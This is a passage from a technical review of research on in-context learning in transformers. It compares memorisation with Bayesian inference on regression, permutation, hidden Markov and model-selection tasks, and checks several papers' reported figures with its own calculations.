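Adding tasks delays this change because it lengthens the record of tasks, which raises ΔK, and makes the two predictors more alike, which lowers ΔL. The delay grows faster than the ratio in the brackets. If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the ratio would quadruple N*. To observe the change in the urn task, the researchers trained for 100,000 steps with up to 128 tasks, 2 million steps with 256, and 10 million with 512.

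They estimated each predictor's complexity by writing it as a short program with any data it needed, then compressing the result with standard software and measuring its size. With three numbers fitted for each set of 11 training runs, the formula closely predicted the models' outputs, including under conditions left out of the fitting. In regression, it accounted for 97% of the variation on average.

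The close fit supports the formula more strongly than it supports the explanation. A program that compresses well is not necessarily easy for a transformer to learn. In three versions of the classification task, the researchers had to multiply the size of the generalising program by five to get a good fit. The formula also doesn't apply at the very start of training, when a model resembles neither predictor.

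They also found that models with wider MLP layers memorised sooner, which appeared in the formula as a smaller penalty for complexity. This result agrees with the higher thresholds that Raventós and colleagues found when they enlarged their small model. A bigger network therefore does not necessarily generalise better on this kind of task.

### Does the general method last?

Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the claim that, above the threshold, a model only gets closer to ridge. In their own regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, models approached both ridge and the memorising predictor during training, but approached the memorising predictor faster. They expect that such models would move away from ridge if trained for long enough. Raventós and colleagues measured absolute distance to ridge with thousands of tasks, so the two results don't conflict, but it is risky to assume that models would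 keep getting closer to ridge indefinitely.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, offer a way to reconcile these results, with two thresholds instead of one. They trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, random sequences in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. When the number of training chains is below the lower threshold, the network memorises them without ever learning the best general method. Between the two thresholds, it learns that method but later loses it, and the method lasts longer as the number of chains approaches the upper threshold. Above the upper threshold, the method appears to last indefinitely. This is an extrapolation from finite training runs, but the researchers also found signs that the network can no longer reliably encode and retrieve individual chains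 at that point.

They attribute the lower threshold to a race between two circuits, which they traced inside the network. The generalising circuit finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol in the prompt and collects the symbols that followed them. It forms after the same number of training steps however many training chains there are. The memorising circuit pools information from the whole prompt to identify which training chain produced it, then retrieves that chain's probabilities from the weights. So in this task the two predictors correspond to different mechanisms inside the network, as well as describing its behaviour.

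Two other 2026 papers derive similar behaviour from simplified models that can be solved mathematically. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the error on new tasks rises during training when there are few training tasks and falls steadily when there are many. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) considers documents generated from a set of topics. The amount of data needed to learn the general solution doesn't depend on the number of topics, but the amount needed to specialise in the training topics does. With enough topics, the model therefore learns the general solution first, keeps it for a period that grows with the number of topics, and then specialises.

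### Generalising as unfinished memorising

The general solution may be a stage in learning the memorising one. Turnbull and Simon (2026) argue this in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* for the regression task of Raventós and colleagues. They analysed kernel machines, which learn by combining a fixed set of functions of the input and cannot develop new internal features. These machines learn simple functions first. They begin with the average of the training tasks, then learn an approximation to ridge, and only with much more data add the complicated terms needed to recognise individual tasks.

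The example with slopes +1 and −1 shows how this can happen. At x = 1 the memorising predictor's estimate is tanh(4y), an S-shaped curve that flattens out at +1 and −1. Suppose a simple learner can only multiply y by a constant c. The value of c that minimises squared error on the two stored slopes is the average of wy divided by the average of y², which is 1/1.25 = 0.8. For y = 0.5 that gives 0.40, exactly the ridge estimate. The learner matches the general method after training on only two tasks because it cannot represent the S-shaped curve.

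This works because the best constant depends only on the mean and variance of the slopes. The pair +1 and −1 has mean 0 and variance 1, like the bell curve. Memorising requires further statistics, which differ between the pair and the bell curve. Turnbull and Simon conclude that what matters is how closely the training tasks resemble a bell curve in these respects, and that the number of tasks matters mainly because a larger random sample resembles it more closely.

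Two experiments tested the idea. In the first, a simple network with fixed features was trained on only four carefully chosen tasks, each with three coefficients. It solved new tasks almost perfectly and had not begun to memorise after a billion training sequences. The second experiment used 12-layer transformers trained on sets of 256 tasks. The sets had the same mean and covariance but differed in kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. Transformers trained on ordinary random tasks began to memorise first. Those trained on tasks with kurtosis closer to that of a bell curve took longer to do so, and those trained on tasks that matched it exactly generalised throughout.

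The transformer experiment is the stronger evidence because it kept the number of tasks fixed and changed only their arrangement. It shows that, at least in this regression task, the number of training tasks is not enough to predict whether a model will generalise. Turnbull and Simon have not shown that the same holds for natural language, where nobody knows what the relevant statistics would be.

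### Finding a model's prior

Most of these comparisons use only predictions, which may not identify the prior behind them. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) gives an example with two coefficients. After one observation, x = (1, 1) and y = 1, two different priors give the same average estimate of the coefficients, (0.5, 0.5). Both therefore predict an average output of 0 for the new input (1, −1), so comparing only average predictions would not distinguish them. But under one prior the output is most likely to be near 0, and under the other it is likely to be well above or below 0.

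To recover the prior, they had a trained model continue a sequence with its own outputs, then fitted coefficients to the completed sequence. Each repetition gives one sampled task, which comes from the model's prior if the prompt is empty and from its posterior if the prompt contains examples.

For a regression model trained on eight tasks, the recovered prior was concentrated near those eight, which is direct evidence of memorisation. With 32 tasks, the recovered posterior first resembled that of the generalising predictor and later moved towards that of the memorising predictor, consistent with the earlier results.

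However, when the model trained on eight tasks received examples of a new task, its recovered posterior matched neither predictor's. Aswadi and colleagues cannot tell whether the model does something else on unfamiliar tasks or their method fails there. The method assumes that the order of the examples eventually stops affecting the model's predictions, which they could not verify.

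## Random permutations and hidden Markov models

Most of the regression experiments limited the number of training tasks to see whether models would memorise them. Agarwal and colleagues instead drew a new hidden rule for every sequence in their Bayesian wind tunnels. They base most of their argument on two of their tasks: learning a random permutation and following a hidden Markov model.

### A new permutation every time

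A permutation is a one-to-one map like those in the three-symbol example. Three symbols have only six permutations, while 20 symbols have 20! ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Each sequence lists inputs and outputs of one random permutation, and the model predicts each output before it appears.

Suppose k − 1 pairs are known and the next input is new. Its output can be any of the 20 − k + 1 unused symbols, and each choice leaves (20 − k)! permutations that fit all k pairs. The unused symbols are therefore equally likely, and the entropy of the output is log₂(20 − k + 1) bits.

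| Pairs already shown | Possible outputs | Probability of each | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.050 | 4.32 |
| 1 | 19 | 0.053 | 4.25 |
| 2 | 18 | 0.056 | 4.17 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.100 | 3.32 |
| 18 | 2 | 0.500 | 1.00 |

Agarwal and colleagues trained a transformer with 2.67 million weights and tested it on 2,000 new permutations. Its entropy error, the average gap between the entropy of its predictions and the exact entropy, was 0.003 bits. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and keeps a fixed-size memory, came within 0.009 bits. An MLP about as large as the transformer, with no attention or memory, was off by 1.85 bits.

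A prediction can have the right entropy and still be wrong. After ten pairs, an even split between the ten outputs already used has an entropy of 3.32 bits, exactly as it should, but gives the true answer no chance at all. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions and the exact ones. For new inputs it averaged 0.0008 nats, or 0.0012 bits. If m symbols remain and a prediction q gives the used ones no probability, its divergence from the exact prediction p is

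D(q‖p) = log m − H(q)

where H(q) is the entropy of q. This is just the shortfall in entropy. What the divergence adds is a check that the model has spread its probability over the right symbols.

Even when a model's predictions match the exact ones perfectly, more than one posterior could have produced them, as in the regression example from Aswadi and colleagues. Half of all permutations are even, meaning that an even number of swaps produces them. A model that considered only the even ones would match the exact predictions for the first 18 outputs and differ only at the 19th, where it would be certain of the answer instead of split between two.

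### What the factorial rules out

Agarwal and colleagues argue that the number of possible permutations, 20!, rules out memorisation. The following calculations, which are not in their paper, test that claim.

The transformer cannot have answered by recalling the test permutation. Training used 150,000 batches of 64 sequences, or 9.6 million permutations, and the chance that a test permutation is among them is about 4 in a trillion. Storing one permutation takes 61 bits, so at the capacity that Morris and colleagues measured, the transformer could store about 157,000 permutations.

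But the model can predict correctly without identifying the permutation, because the right answer for a new input depends only on which outputs have already appeared. This set of outputs is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it contains all the evidence needed for the correct prediction. There are at most 2²⁰ − 1 such sets, or about a million. Of these, 184,756 have ten elements, and a sequence of different inputs passes through exactly one of them, so each came up about 52 times in training. There are fewer sets of any other size, so each of those came up more often. The model had therefore already been trained on the sets it encountered in testing, even though the test permutations were new.

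The paper is inconsistent about the amount of training data. One passage gives the number of training samples as 10⁵, but according to another, every batch contained fresh permutations. If the first figure is right, more than half of the ten-element sets never came up in training, and the test is a better one. The description with fresh batches is more detailed, so 52 is the safer figure.

A table of answers for every set would take about 21 million bits, at 20 bits per set. That is about twice the transformer's measured capacity of 9.6 million bits, though still below the ceiling of 16 bits per weight. A complete table is therefore unlikely, but the margin is much smaller than 20! suggests. A table would also be unnecessary, because the network must collect the outputs in the prompt before it can look up their set, and it can then get the exact answer by lowering the score of each one.

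A model therefore can't store all 20! permutations, but it could still learn the rule "spread the probability evenly over the unused symbols". The size of the hypothesis space is a poor measure of how hard a task is. If outputs could repeat, there would be 20²⁰ ≈ 10²⁶ possible maps, far more than there are permutations, but the right answer for a new input would always be 1/20 for each symbol, so a model could answer perfectly while ignoring the prompt.

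Following this rule is inference by the definition used here, because the answer comes from the evidence, by a procedure that works for permutations the model has not encountered. It isn't a heuristic, since it is right for every new input. It resembles Book B in Levesque's argument, the pamphlet that works for any list of numbers. But the inference is very simple. Agarwal and colleagues call it "hypothesis elimination", which would give the same answers, but the network could produce these results without representing 20! hypotheses and eliminating them. The rule also works only because every permutation is equally likely. If some kinds were more common than others, the set of used outputs would not be enough to determine the answer.

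The paper is also inconsistent about repeated inputs. It states that inputs never repeat within a sequence, but also reports results for inputs that do. On those, the model has to find the earlier occurrence and copy its output, and the divergence was below 10⁻⁶ nats. The MLP's score suggests that the test did include repeats. Over 19 positions, a model that always gave each symbol a probability of 1/20 would have an entropy error of 1.11 bits if inputs never repeated, and 1.85 bits if each input were a random draw, so that about a third were repeats. The MLP scored exactly 1.85 bits, so it had apparently learnt nothing from the prompt.

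### Following a hidden state

A hidden Markov model is a process that moves at random between states nobody can observe. At each step it emits a visible symbol, with probabilities that depend on its state. An observer who knows these probabilities can use the forward algorithm to work out how likely each state is from the symbols so far. The algorithm repeats the same update for every symbol.

Suppose a process has two states, and at each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.8 and switches with probability 0.2. State 1 emits "a" with probability 0.9 and "b" with probability 0.1, while state 2 emits "a" with probability 0.3 and "b" with probability 0.7. Before seeing the next symbol, an observer gives state 1 a probability of 0.6 and state 2 a probability of 0.4. The next symbol is "b".

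1. Allow for the move. State 1 now has a probability of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, and state 2 has 0.44.
2. Multiply each by its probability of emitting "b". This gives 0.56 × 0.1 = 0.056 and 0.44 × 0.7 = 0.308.
3. Divide by the total, 0.364. The new probabilities are 0.15 and 0.85.

In general, the new probability of state s after a symbol o is proportional to

E(o | s) × Σ T(s | s′) α(s′), summed over all s′

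where α holds the old probabilities, T the chances of moving between states and E the chances of emitting each symbol.

Agarwal and colleagues used processes with five states and five symbols and drew new tables T and E for every sequence. A header at the start of each sequence gives the model both tables, so it only has to infer the current state. They trained a transformer on sequences of 20 symbols and tested it on longer ones. They also trained a version with no attention in its top two layers. The table gives the entropy errors in bits.

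| Sequence length | Full transformer | No attention in top two layers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.000075 | 0.0016 |
| 30 | 0.0125 | 0.555 |
| 50 | 0.0288 | 1.79 |

The version without late attention did well at length 20, but its performance collapsed at longer lengths. A network can therefore have an error of less than 0.002 bits on new processes without having learnt a procedure that works at other lengths.

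The full transformer held up much better. Agarwal and colleagues report that its error grew smoothly, with no jump after position 20, and call this strong evidence of a recursive procedure that doesn't depend on position. Their averages suggest a more modest conclusion, that the procedure carries over to later positions but with a large loss of precision. The model reads from left to right, so its first 20 answers are the same however long the sequence is, and all the extra error must come from later positions. The error is therefore about 0.037 bits for positions 21 to 30 and 0.053 bits for positions 31 to 50, compared with 0.000075 bits for the first 20. A procedure that didn't depend on position would be as accurate at position 25 as at position 15.

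It is surprising that it carries over to longer sequences at all, because the transformer adds a separate learned vector to the input at each position. Training on sequences of 20 symbols would never have adjusted the vectors for positions after the 20th.

### Why the Markov task is harder to shortcut

In the permutation task, a million sets of used outputs cover every situation, but no such list exists for the Markov task. The right answer there depends on the 40 independent numbers in the two tables and on the current probabilities of the states, which can take any values. Even if every table entry were rounded to the nearest 0.05, there would be 1.8 × 10⁴⁰ pairs of tables. The order of the symbols also affects the answer, whereas the order of the used outputs in a permutation does not.

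A model could still do very well here with a shortcut that Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, describe as a heuristic that uses only the most recent tokens. In a random process of the kind Agarwal and colleagues used, the influence of an earlier state typically shrinks to a little over a third of its size at each step, by a rough estimate from the spread of the numbers in T, so less than a ten-thousandth is left after ten steps. A model that started from even odds over the hidden states ten symbols ago would usually be almost exactly right at any sequence length, so a test on longer sequences cannot distinguish it from one that keeps a running belief. Agarwal and colleagues do not compare their transformer with such a predictor.

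A model that used this shortcut would still have to do most of the work, though. It would have to combine ten symbols with two tables it had never seen before, in the right order, which is inference from part of the evidence. That makes the Markov result better evidence against memorisation than the permutation result, even though five hidden states sound less impressive than 20! permutations.

The researchers also renumbered the hidden states at random and rearranged both tables to match. The error for each process stayed almost the same, so the model doesn't rely on how the states are numbered. This is a mild test because they had drawn the tables so that every order of the states was equally likely. Renumbering therefore gives another typical process and wouldn't change any model's average error.

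### Figures that do not fit together

Elsewhere in the paper, a transformer's entropy error on the Markov task at length 20 is 0.049 bits, some 650 times the figure above. Agarwal and colleagues explain that this result comes from a comparison with other architectures, for which they used a smaller model than their best one. But they give the smaller model's size as 2.7 million weights and the best model's as 2.68 million. The best model is probably larger than stated, since its nine layers of width 256, with MLPs of width 1,024, come to about 7.1 million weights. The same calculation for the permutation model gives 2.65 million, close to the published number.

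The paper is also unclear about what the model was predicting. One passage describes the target as the hidden state and another as the next symbol. The two are not interchangeable, because in the two-state example the state has an entropy of 0.62 bits after the update but the next symbol has almost 1 bit. The paper gives each process random starting probabilities but doesn't list them among the contents of the header. A model without them could hardly come within 0.000075 bits on average, because its error on the first symbol alone would be too large. Either the header contains more than the paper describes, or the exact answers assumed a standard start.

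A smaller problem is that the reported divergences and distances between predictions are inconsistent. For the Markov task, the average divergence D was 0.00011 nats. The average total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two predictions give to any set of outcomes, was 0.018. By Pinsker's inequality, this average cannot exceed √(D/2), or about 0.007. For the permutation task, the average distance was 0.027, which is also above its limit of 0.020. All these numbers are small, so the transformers were clearly close to the exact answers. But some of the figures must be wrong or come from different samples, so the paper can't establish that the match is exact to four decimal places.

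### Four kinds of network

The comparison between architectures includes Mamba, a newer design that, like an LSTM, carries a running summary forward, but how much of the summary it keeps depends on each token. The comparison also includes a recall task in which each sequence lists pairs of symbols and then repeats the first symbol of some pairs, and the network has to supply the second.

| Network | Permutations (bits of error) | Markov task (bits of error) | Recall (correct) |
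|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | – |

(The transformer's permutation error is 0.007 bits here and 0.003 in the main results.)

Agarwal and colleagues conclude from this pattern that Bayesian prediction draws on separate abilities. The permutation task requires accumulating evidence about something fixed, the Markov task requires updating beliefs about something that changes, and the recall task requires retrieving an item by its content. In their account, transformers have all three abilities, Mamba is weak only at retrieval, LSTMs can only accumulate evidence, and MLPs have none of them.

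The MLP's failure suggests that storing answers was not an easy way to do well, since the MLP had about as many weights as the transformer and the same training data. However, the paper describes the MLP in one place as receiving the whole prompt and in another as processing each position separately. If it processed each position separately, it would have had no evidence to work with, and we could not infer anything about memorisation from its failure.

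The division into abilities is less secure. If about a third of the inputs in the permutation test were repeats, the LSTM must have recognised them to score so well. Training would then have pushed it to retrieve their outputs, which it supposedly cannot do. Mamba's lead over the transformer on the Markov task also depends on which transformer it is compared with, since the best one had an error of 0.000075 bits. The researchers acknowledge that better training could narrow the gaps. The contrast was milder on a regression task with three coefficients, where the average divergence was 0.034 nats for a transformer and 0.22 for an MLP.

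### Inside the permutation network

Agarwal and colleagues propose that the transformer first sets up a separate direction for each symbol, then rules out symbols layer by layer, and finally refines its probabilities. As evidence, they report that removing any one layer increased the error at least tenfold, that one attention head in the first layer mattered much more than the others, and that attention in later layers concentrated on the symbols that were still possible. The network therefore needs all its layers, but a network that only lowered the scores of used symbols might produce the same results.

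Two other pieces of evidence are weaker than they look. The researchers found that the vectors the first layer uses to recognise symbols were closer to being at right angles to each other than random vectors, with an average cosine of 0.052 against 0.082. But random vectors with the stated 192 dimensions should average only about 0.058, which is close to the measured 0.052. The researchers also found that, late in training, the outputs of attention lay along a smooth curve ordered by the entropy of the exact posterior. For new inputs in this task, that entropy depends only on how many different outputs have appeared, so the curve could equally reflect that count.

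### Beliefs with a predictable shape

A test with few hidden states can still be informative if theory predicts more than the answers. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a fixed process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols, A, B and C. Each state strongly favours one symbol. A predictor's belief is the set of probabilities it gives the three states, which are equal at the start. After an A, the belief is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). After A then B, it is (0.36, 0.59, 0.05), and after B then A, it is (0.59, 0.36, 0.05).

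Each belief corresponds to a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol and looked for this pattern in the 64 numbers in its last layer at each position. Using linear regression on a fifth of the inputs, they found a projection of those numbers onto a plane that reproduced the fractal for the remaining inputs. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each was paired with the wrong input, every point landed in the middle of the triangle.

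The task is small enough that the network could have memorised a table. There are only 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible ten-symbol sequences, and training covered 64 million sequences, so most would have come up many times. The fractal is also consistent with a table. Balcells and colleagues point out that in Mess3 a linear formula converts the probabilities of the next symbol into the belief. A network that had only stored the right predictions could therefore contain the same pattern.

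Shai and colleagues ran a better test on another process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same. An observer who doesn't know where in the cycle the process is can be in any of 36 belief states. Several of these give the same prediction for the next bit but different ones for the bits after it. The distances between the transformer's internal points matched the distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match), compared with only 0.31 for the distances between next-bit predictions. So the network keeps distinctions that it doesn't need for its current answer, and that a table of next-bit answers would not need to contain.

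In this case the beliefs were spread over several layers and did not appear in any single one. Shai and colleagues also mention a hand-built transformer that solves the same task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. A network could therefore have the beliefs even if a search for the geometry failed. Finding the geometry also does not show how the network updates its beliefs, which Shai and colleagues acknowledge they did not test directly.

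They also cite work that found the same geometry in recurrent networks, which include LSTMs. The LSTM may therefore have failed in the wind tunnel because it had to read a new process from the header each time, not because it could not update beliefs.

### How attention approximates the update

The forward algorithm works in sequence, since each belief depends on the one before, but an attention layer processes all positions at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out how a one-layer transformer handles this mismatch on Mess3.

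They proposed that attention starts from even odds and adds a separate correction for each symbol in the prompt. The correction is the change in belief that the symbol would cause on its own, and it shrinks by a factor of 1 − 3x for every step back, where x is the chance of moving from one state to another particular state. With x = 0.15, for example, the factor is 0.55. Suppose that a single A would raise the probability of its favoured state from 0.33 to 0.60, a correction of 0.267. After three As, the sum is

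0.333 + 0.267 × (1 + 0.55 + 0.30) = 0.83

The exact answer is 0.79. With more As, the sum approaches 0.93, while the exact answer approaches 0.82. The sum overshoots because it counts each symbol as new evidence, without accounting for what the other symbols already show. With the settings that Shai and colleagues used, the sum could exceed 1.

The trained networks fitted this account. Attention weakened with distance at the predicted rate, almost regardless of the symbols. After the attention layer, the internal points formed the fractal predicted from the sums, which looks different from the exact one. The MLP layer then changed it into the exact shape. The match after attention was less close when each state favoured its symbol more strongly.

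If x is more than 1/3, the factor is negative and the corrections alternate between raising and lowering a probability. Attention weights cannot be negative, so Piotrowski and colleagues expected that one attention head would not be enough. As they expected, networks with one head represented the beliefs poorly. Networks with two heads succeeded, with one head supplying the positive corrections and the other the negative ones.

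This weighting is stronger evidence against a lookup table than any count of possible inputs, because storing 59,049 sequences separately would give no reason to expect a network to weight symbols by their distance, at a rate fixed by the hidden process. However, the account predicts the wrong sign for the network's input vectors at the first two positions, and it gives no formula for the MLP layer, which turns an approximation into the right answer.

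### Close to Bayes' rule, but not converging on it

Longer training can bring such networks closer to the exact beliefs, but the improvement may not last. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 small transformers on Mess3 for ten times as long as Shai and colleagues had. The error in their internal beliefs kept falling, roughly as a power law, along with the error in their predictions. But in one network trained for a hundred times as long, the error in the beliefs stopped falling, then rose and began to level off.

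Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network is approaching a nearby representation that it can achieve, since a finite transformer cannot express the exact posterior for this process. The network would pass close to the exact beliefs on the way, which would explain the dip. Only one network was trained for that long, and a simple version of the explanation did not fit its error curve in detail.

Balcells and colleagues looked for the same geometry in six open language models that had not been trained on the task. They gave the language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of which they had designed. The predictions stopped improving after 5,000 to 10,000 letters. For each combination of language model and hidden Markov model, linear regression at the best layer recovered the beliefs with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

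Qwen3.5-9B's predictions do not rule out the shortcut, because they were typically about as accurate as those of a predictor that knew the process but used only the last three to five letters. Balcells and colleagues therefore also changed the beliefs inside the models. When they replaced the belief at the last ten positions with one from a different sequence, the output moved towards the prediction that the new belief implied. Replacing it with a random belief did not have this effect. This suggests that the models use the beliefs. But the change could be due only to the part of the belief that determines the prediction for the next letter. Balcells and colleagues could not settle whether the rest of the belief influences later predictions.

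## Choosing between kinds of permutation

In the permutation test, Agarwal and colleagues drew every rule from the set of all permutations, so the network only had to work out which symbols were left. In a follow-up from July 2026, two members of that group and a third researcher made half of the rules follow a pattern. The network had to predict the next symbol and also infer what kind of rule produced the examples, which statisticians call model selection.

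A year earlier, Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on a similar choice in *In-Context Occam's Razor*. Their sequences came from Markov chains in which the next symbol depended on either the last symbol or the last three. A chain of the second kind can reproduce any chain of the first, so a network could treat every sequence as the more complex kind. The transformers instead used one symbol of context for the simple chains and three for the complex ones. The follow-up adds the exact probability of each kind of rule.

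### Rotation or arbitrary permutation

The symbols are the integers from 0 to 15. A rotation adds the same shift c to every number and starts again from 0 after 15, so y = x + c mod 16. There are 16 rotations, one for each shift, and 16! ≈ 2.1 × 10¹³ permutations in total. Each sequence is equally likely to come from a rotation or from an arbitrary permutation.

Suppose that 3 goes to 8 and 10 goes to 15. Both numbers move by 5, as they would in a rotation, but an arbitrary permutation could also do this by chance. Under a rotation, the first output is equally likely to be any of the 16 numbers, and every later output is certain. Any number of consistent pairs therefore has a probability of 1/16. Under an arbitrary permutation, the first output has a probability of 1/16, the second 1/15, the third 1/14 and so on. The evidence ratio after k consistent pairs is the first probability divided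 by the second, which for k of 2 or more is

15 × 14 × … × (17 − k)

With even prior odds, a ratio of R gives the rotations a posterior probability of R/(R + 1). The last two columns give the entropy of the exact prediction and that of a prediction that ignores rotations and only rules out symbols already used.

| Consistent pairs | Evidence ratio | Probability of a rotation | Exact entropy (bits) | Entropy from ruling out used symbols |
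|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.77 | 3.91 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.938 | 0.53 | 3.81 |
| 3 | 210 | 0.995 | 0.06 | 3.70 |
| 4 | 2,730 | 0.9996 | 0.006 | 3.58 |

After the two pairs above, the exact prediction for 12 is 1 (17 minus 16) with probability 0.942, and each of the other 13 unused numbers has probability 1/224. A single pair that breaks the pattern reduces the probability of a rotation to zero. When the researchers inserted such a pair, the uncertainty in the network's predictions jumped in one step, as it should.

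### Rules that need no arithmetic

An involution is a rule that undoes itself, so f(f(x)) = x. The researchers also required every symbol to move, so each involution divides the 16 symbols into eight pairs that swap places. The first symbol has 15 possible partners, the next unpaired symbol has 13, and so on, which makes 15 × 13 × 11 × … × 1 = 2,027,025 involutions.

If 3 goes to 9, an involution must send 9 to 3. To check this, a network only has to find which earlier input produced 9. The check still works if we rename all the symbols consistently. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes such rules as depending on the relation between tokens rather than on their identity. But a network can't apply a rotation such as "five places further on" without knowing the order of the symbols.

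New inputs provide little evidence for an involution. If 3 goes to 9, the evidence ratio is (1/15)/(1/16) = 1.07, because an involution cannot send 3 to itself. If 5 then goes to 12, the ratio rises to 1.23. But if the next input is 9 and its output is 3, the ratio rises to 17.2 and the probability of an involution rises to 0.95, because an involution makes that output certain, while an arbitrary permutation gives it a probability of 1/14. The researchers arranged the inputs so that a check like this followed every two new inputs.

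They also tested involutions against 3-cycles, rules that move symbols round in groups of three (a to b, b to c, c to a). With 12 symbols there are 10,395 involutions and 246,400 3-cycle rules, and no rule is both. If a goes to b, checking where b goes is enough to decide between them, because an involution sends b back to a and a 3-cycle rule sends it on to c.

### Fixed and opaque symbols

The researchers trained transformers with 2.8 million weights on each choice, in two versions. With fixed symbols, a token always stands for the same number. With opaque symbols, the data generator reassigns the tokens at random for every sequence. For rotations, each sequence then starts with a header showing which token stands for which number, so the exact answer is still available. The involution tests need no header. The table gives the entropy errors in bits.

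| Choice | Fixed symbols | Opaque symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation or arbitrary permutation | 0.12 | 1.28 |
| Multiplication, cx mod 17, or arbitrary permutation | 0.03 | 1.17 |
| Involution or arbitrary permutation | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Involution or 3-cycles | 0.077 | 0.076 |

Opaque symbols made no difference to the involution tests but ruined performance on rotations. A calculation that is not in the paper gives an average error of about 1.275 bits for a predictor that never considers rotations and only rules out used symbols, or 1.195 if the average includes the last answer, which is never in doubt. With 64 symbols the same calculation gives 2.29 bits, and the researchers measured 2.30, so the networks had apparently learnt nothing about rotations.

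With opaque symbols, larger networks did little better. The error was 1.20 bits at 25 million weights, 1.19 at 152 million and 1.17 at 316 million, whereas with fixed symbols it fell to 0.008 at 25 million and 0.005 at 152 million. Training the 25-million-weight network for 500,000 steps instead of 150,000 didn't help either. That longer run is hard to interpret, though, because the error with fixed symbols was still 0.167 bits after 200,000 steps, while a network of the same size had reached 0.008 in the standard run. The settings of the two runs probably differed in some way the paper doesn't describe.

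In a further control, the researchers gave the numbers arbitrary labels but kept the same labels in every sequence. The error was 0.009 bits, so a network can handle arbitrary labels as long as they don't change from one sequence to the next.

The networks trained on opaque rotations ignored the header. Their attention to it was almost exactly what they would have paid if they had spread their attention evenly, and a wrong header or none at all left the error unchanged. Reading a header is easy to learn, however. A network trained only to translate tokens into numbers got every one right within 1,500 steps. Another network had to translate a token, add a shift and give the token for the result. It got only 18.6% right after 150,000 steps, compared with 6.25% for guessing. (The paper doesn't explain how this network was supposed to know the shift.)

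The researchers conclude that networks learn arithmetic only when each token's meaning stays the same. They argue that training can then build a fixed mapping from each token to its number, and from the numbers to the answer. When a token's number changes with every sequence, a mapping that helps with one sequence is wrong for the next, and the weight updates cancel out.

### A table with 256 entries

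Lookup would also explain these results, though the paper does not include this explanation or the calculations that support it. With 16 shifts and 16 inputs, the complete table of rotations has 256 entries of 4 bits each, or 1,024 bits. At the capacity that Morris and colleagues measured, a network with 2.8 million weights could store nearly 10,000 such tables. The network could use the first pair to look up the shift, then look up the answer for each new input.

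This account also predicts the result of the control with fixed arbitrary labels, since these only rearrange the entries of the table. Reassigning the labels for every sequence makes the table useless, because 16 relabelled symbols have about 160 billion different sets of rotations, far too many to store separately.

The experiments therefore cannot distinguish arithmetic from lookup. Training must have included all 256 entries many times, and only the sequences were new. Withholding some combinations of shift and input from training, as in the grokking experiments, would be a simple way to tell the two explanations apart.

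The multiplication test does not independently support the researchers' account, because it is equivalent to the rotation test. Every number from 1 to 16 is a power of 3 mod 17, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents mod 16. For example, 9 is 3² and 10 is 3³, and their product is 90, which is 5 mod 17, or 3⁵. The multiplication table is therefore the 256-entry rotation table with the symbols renamed.

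A network starts training with no information about what its tokens mean, so rotations on fixed numbers, rotations on fixed arbitrary labels and multiplication are all the same problem for it. Yet the errors were 0.12, 0.009 and 0.03 bits respectively, and these gaps must come from details of the training. The gap between 0.12 bits for rotations and 0.011 for involutions is therefore weak evidence of a difference between the two kinds of permutation, especially as the involution networks trained for twice as long.

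A short rule is also enough for involutions. Because the checks come in a fixed order, the correct probability for the swapped answer depends only on the check's position and on whether an earlier observation has ruled out an involution. A network that can find and copy a symbol needs at most eight stored probabilities to get every check right. The researchers accept that they would have to randomise the order to rule out a shortcut based on position. Still, finding and copying works for involutions and labels that the network has never seen, so it counts as inference, even if it is much simpler than comparing two million involutions with 16! permutations.

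### Calculating with symbols that change

One experiment seems to contradict the claim about stable meanings. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025, *In-Context Algebra*) trained a four-layer transformer on lines such as "ab = c", in which two symbols combine to give a third. The hidden operation was often addition modulo a number from 3 to 10, and in other cases it combined the rotations and reflections of a polygon. The 16 symbols changed their meanings in every sequence, and there was no header. The network answered almost perfectly even when neither the question nor its reverse ("ba") had appeared before, and it did as well on kinds of eight-element operation absent from its training.

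Todd and colleagues found that the network did this without working out which number each symbol stood for. For example, no answer appears twice in the same row of an addition table, so if a row has four possible answers and three have appeared, the missing entry must be the fourth. The network also learnt to recognise the symbol that acts like zero, which leaves every other symbol unchanged when added to it.

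One could reply that these are relational rules, like the check for involutions, rather than arithmetic. That reply preserves the researchers' explanation by narrowing it. Networks can add correctly over changing symbols if the prompt contains enough of the addition table. The rotation test is different because the network must connect a header to a table or procedure already stored in its weights.

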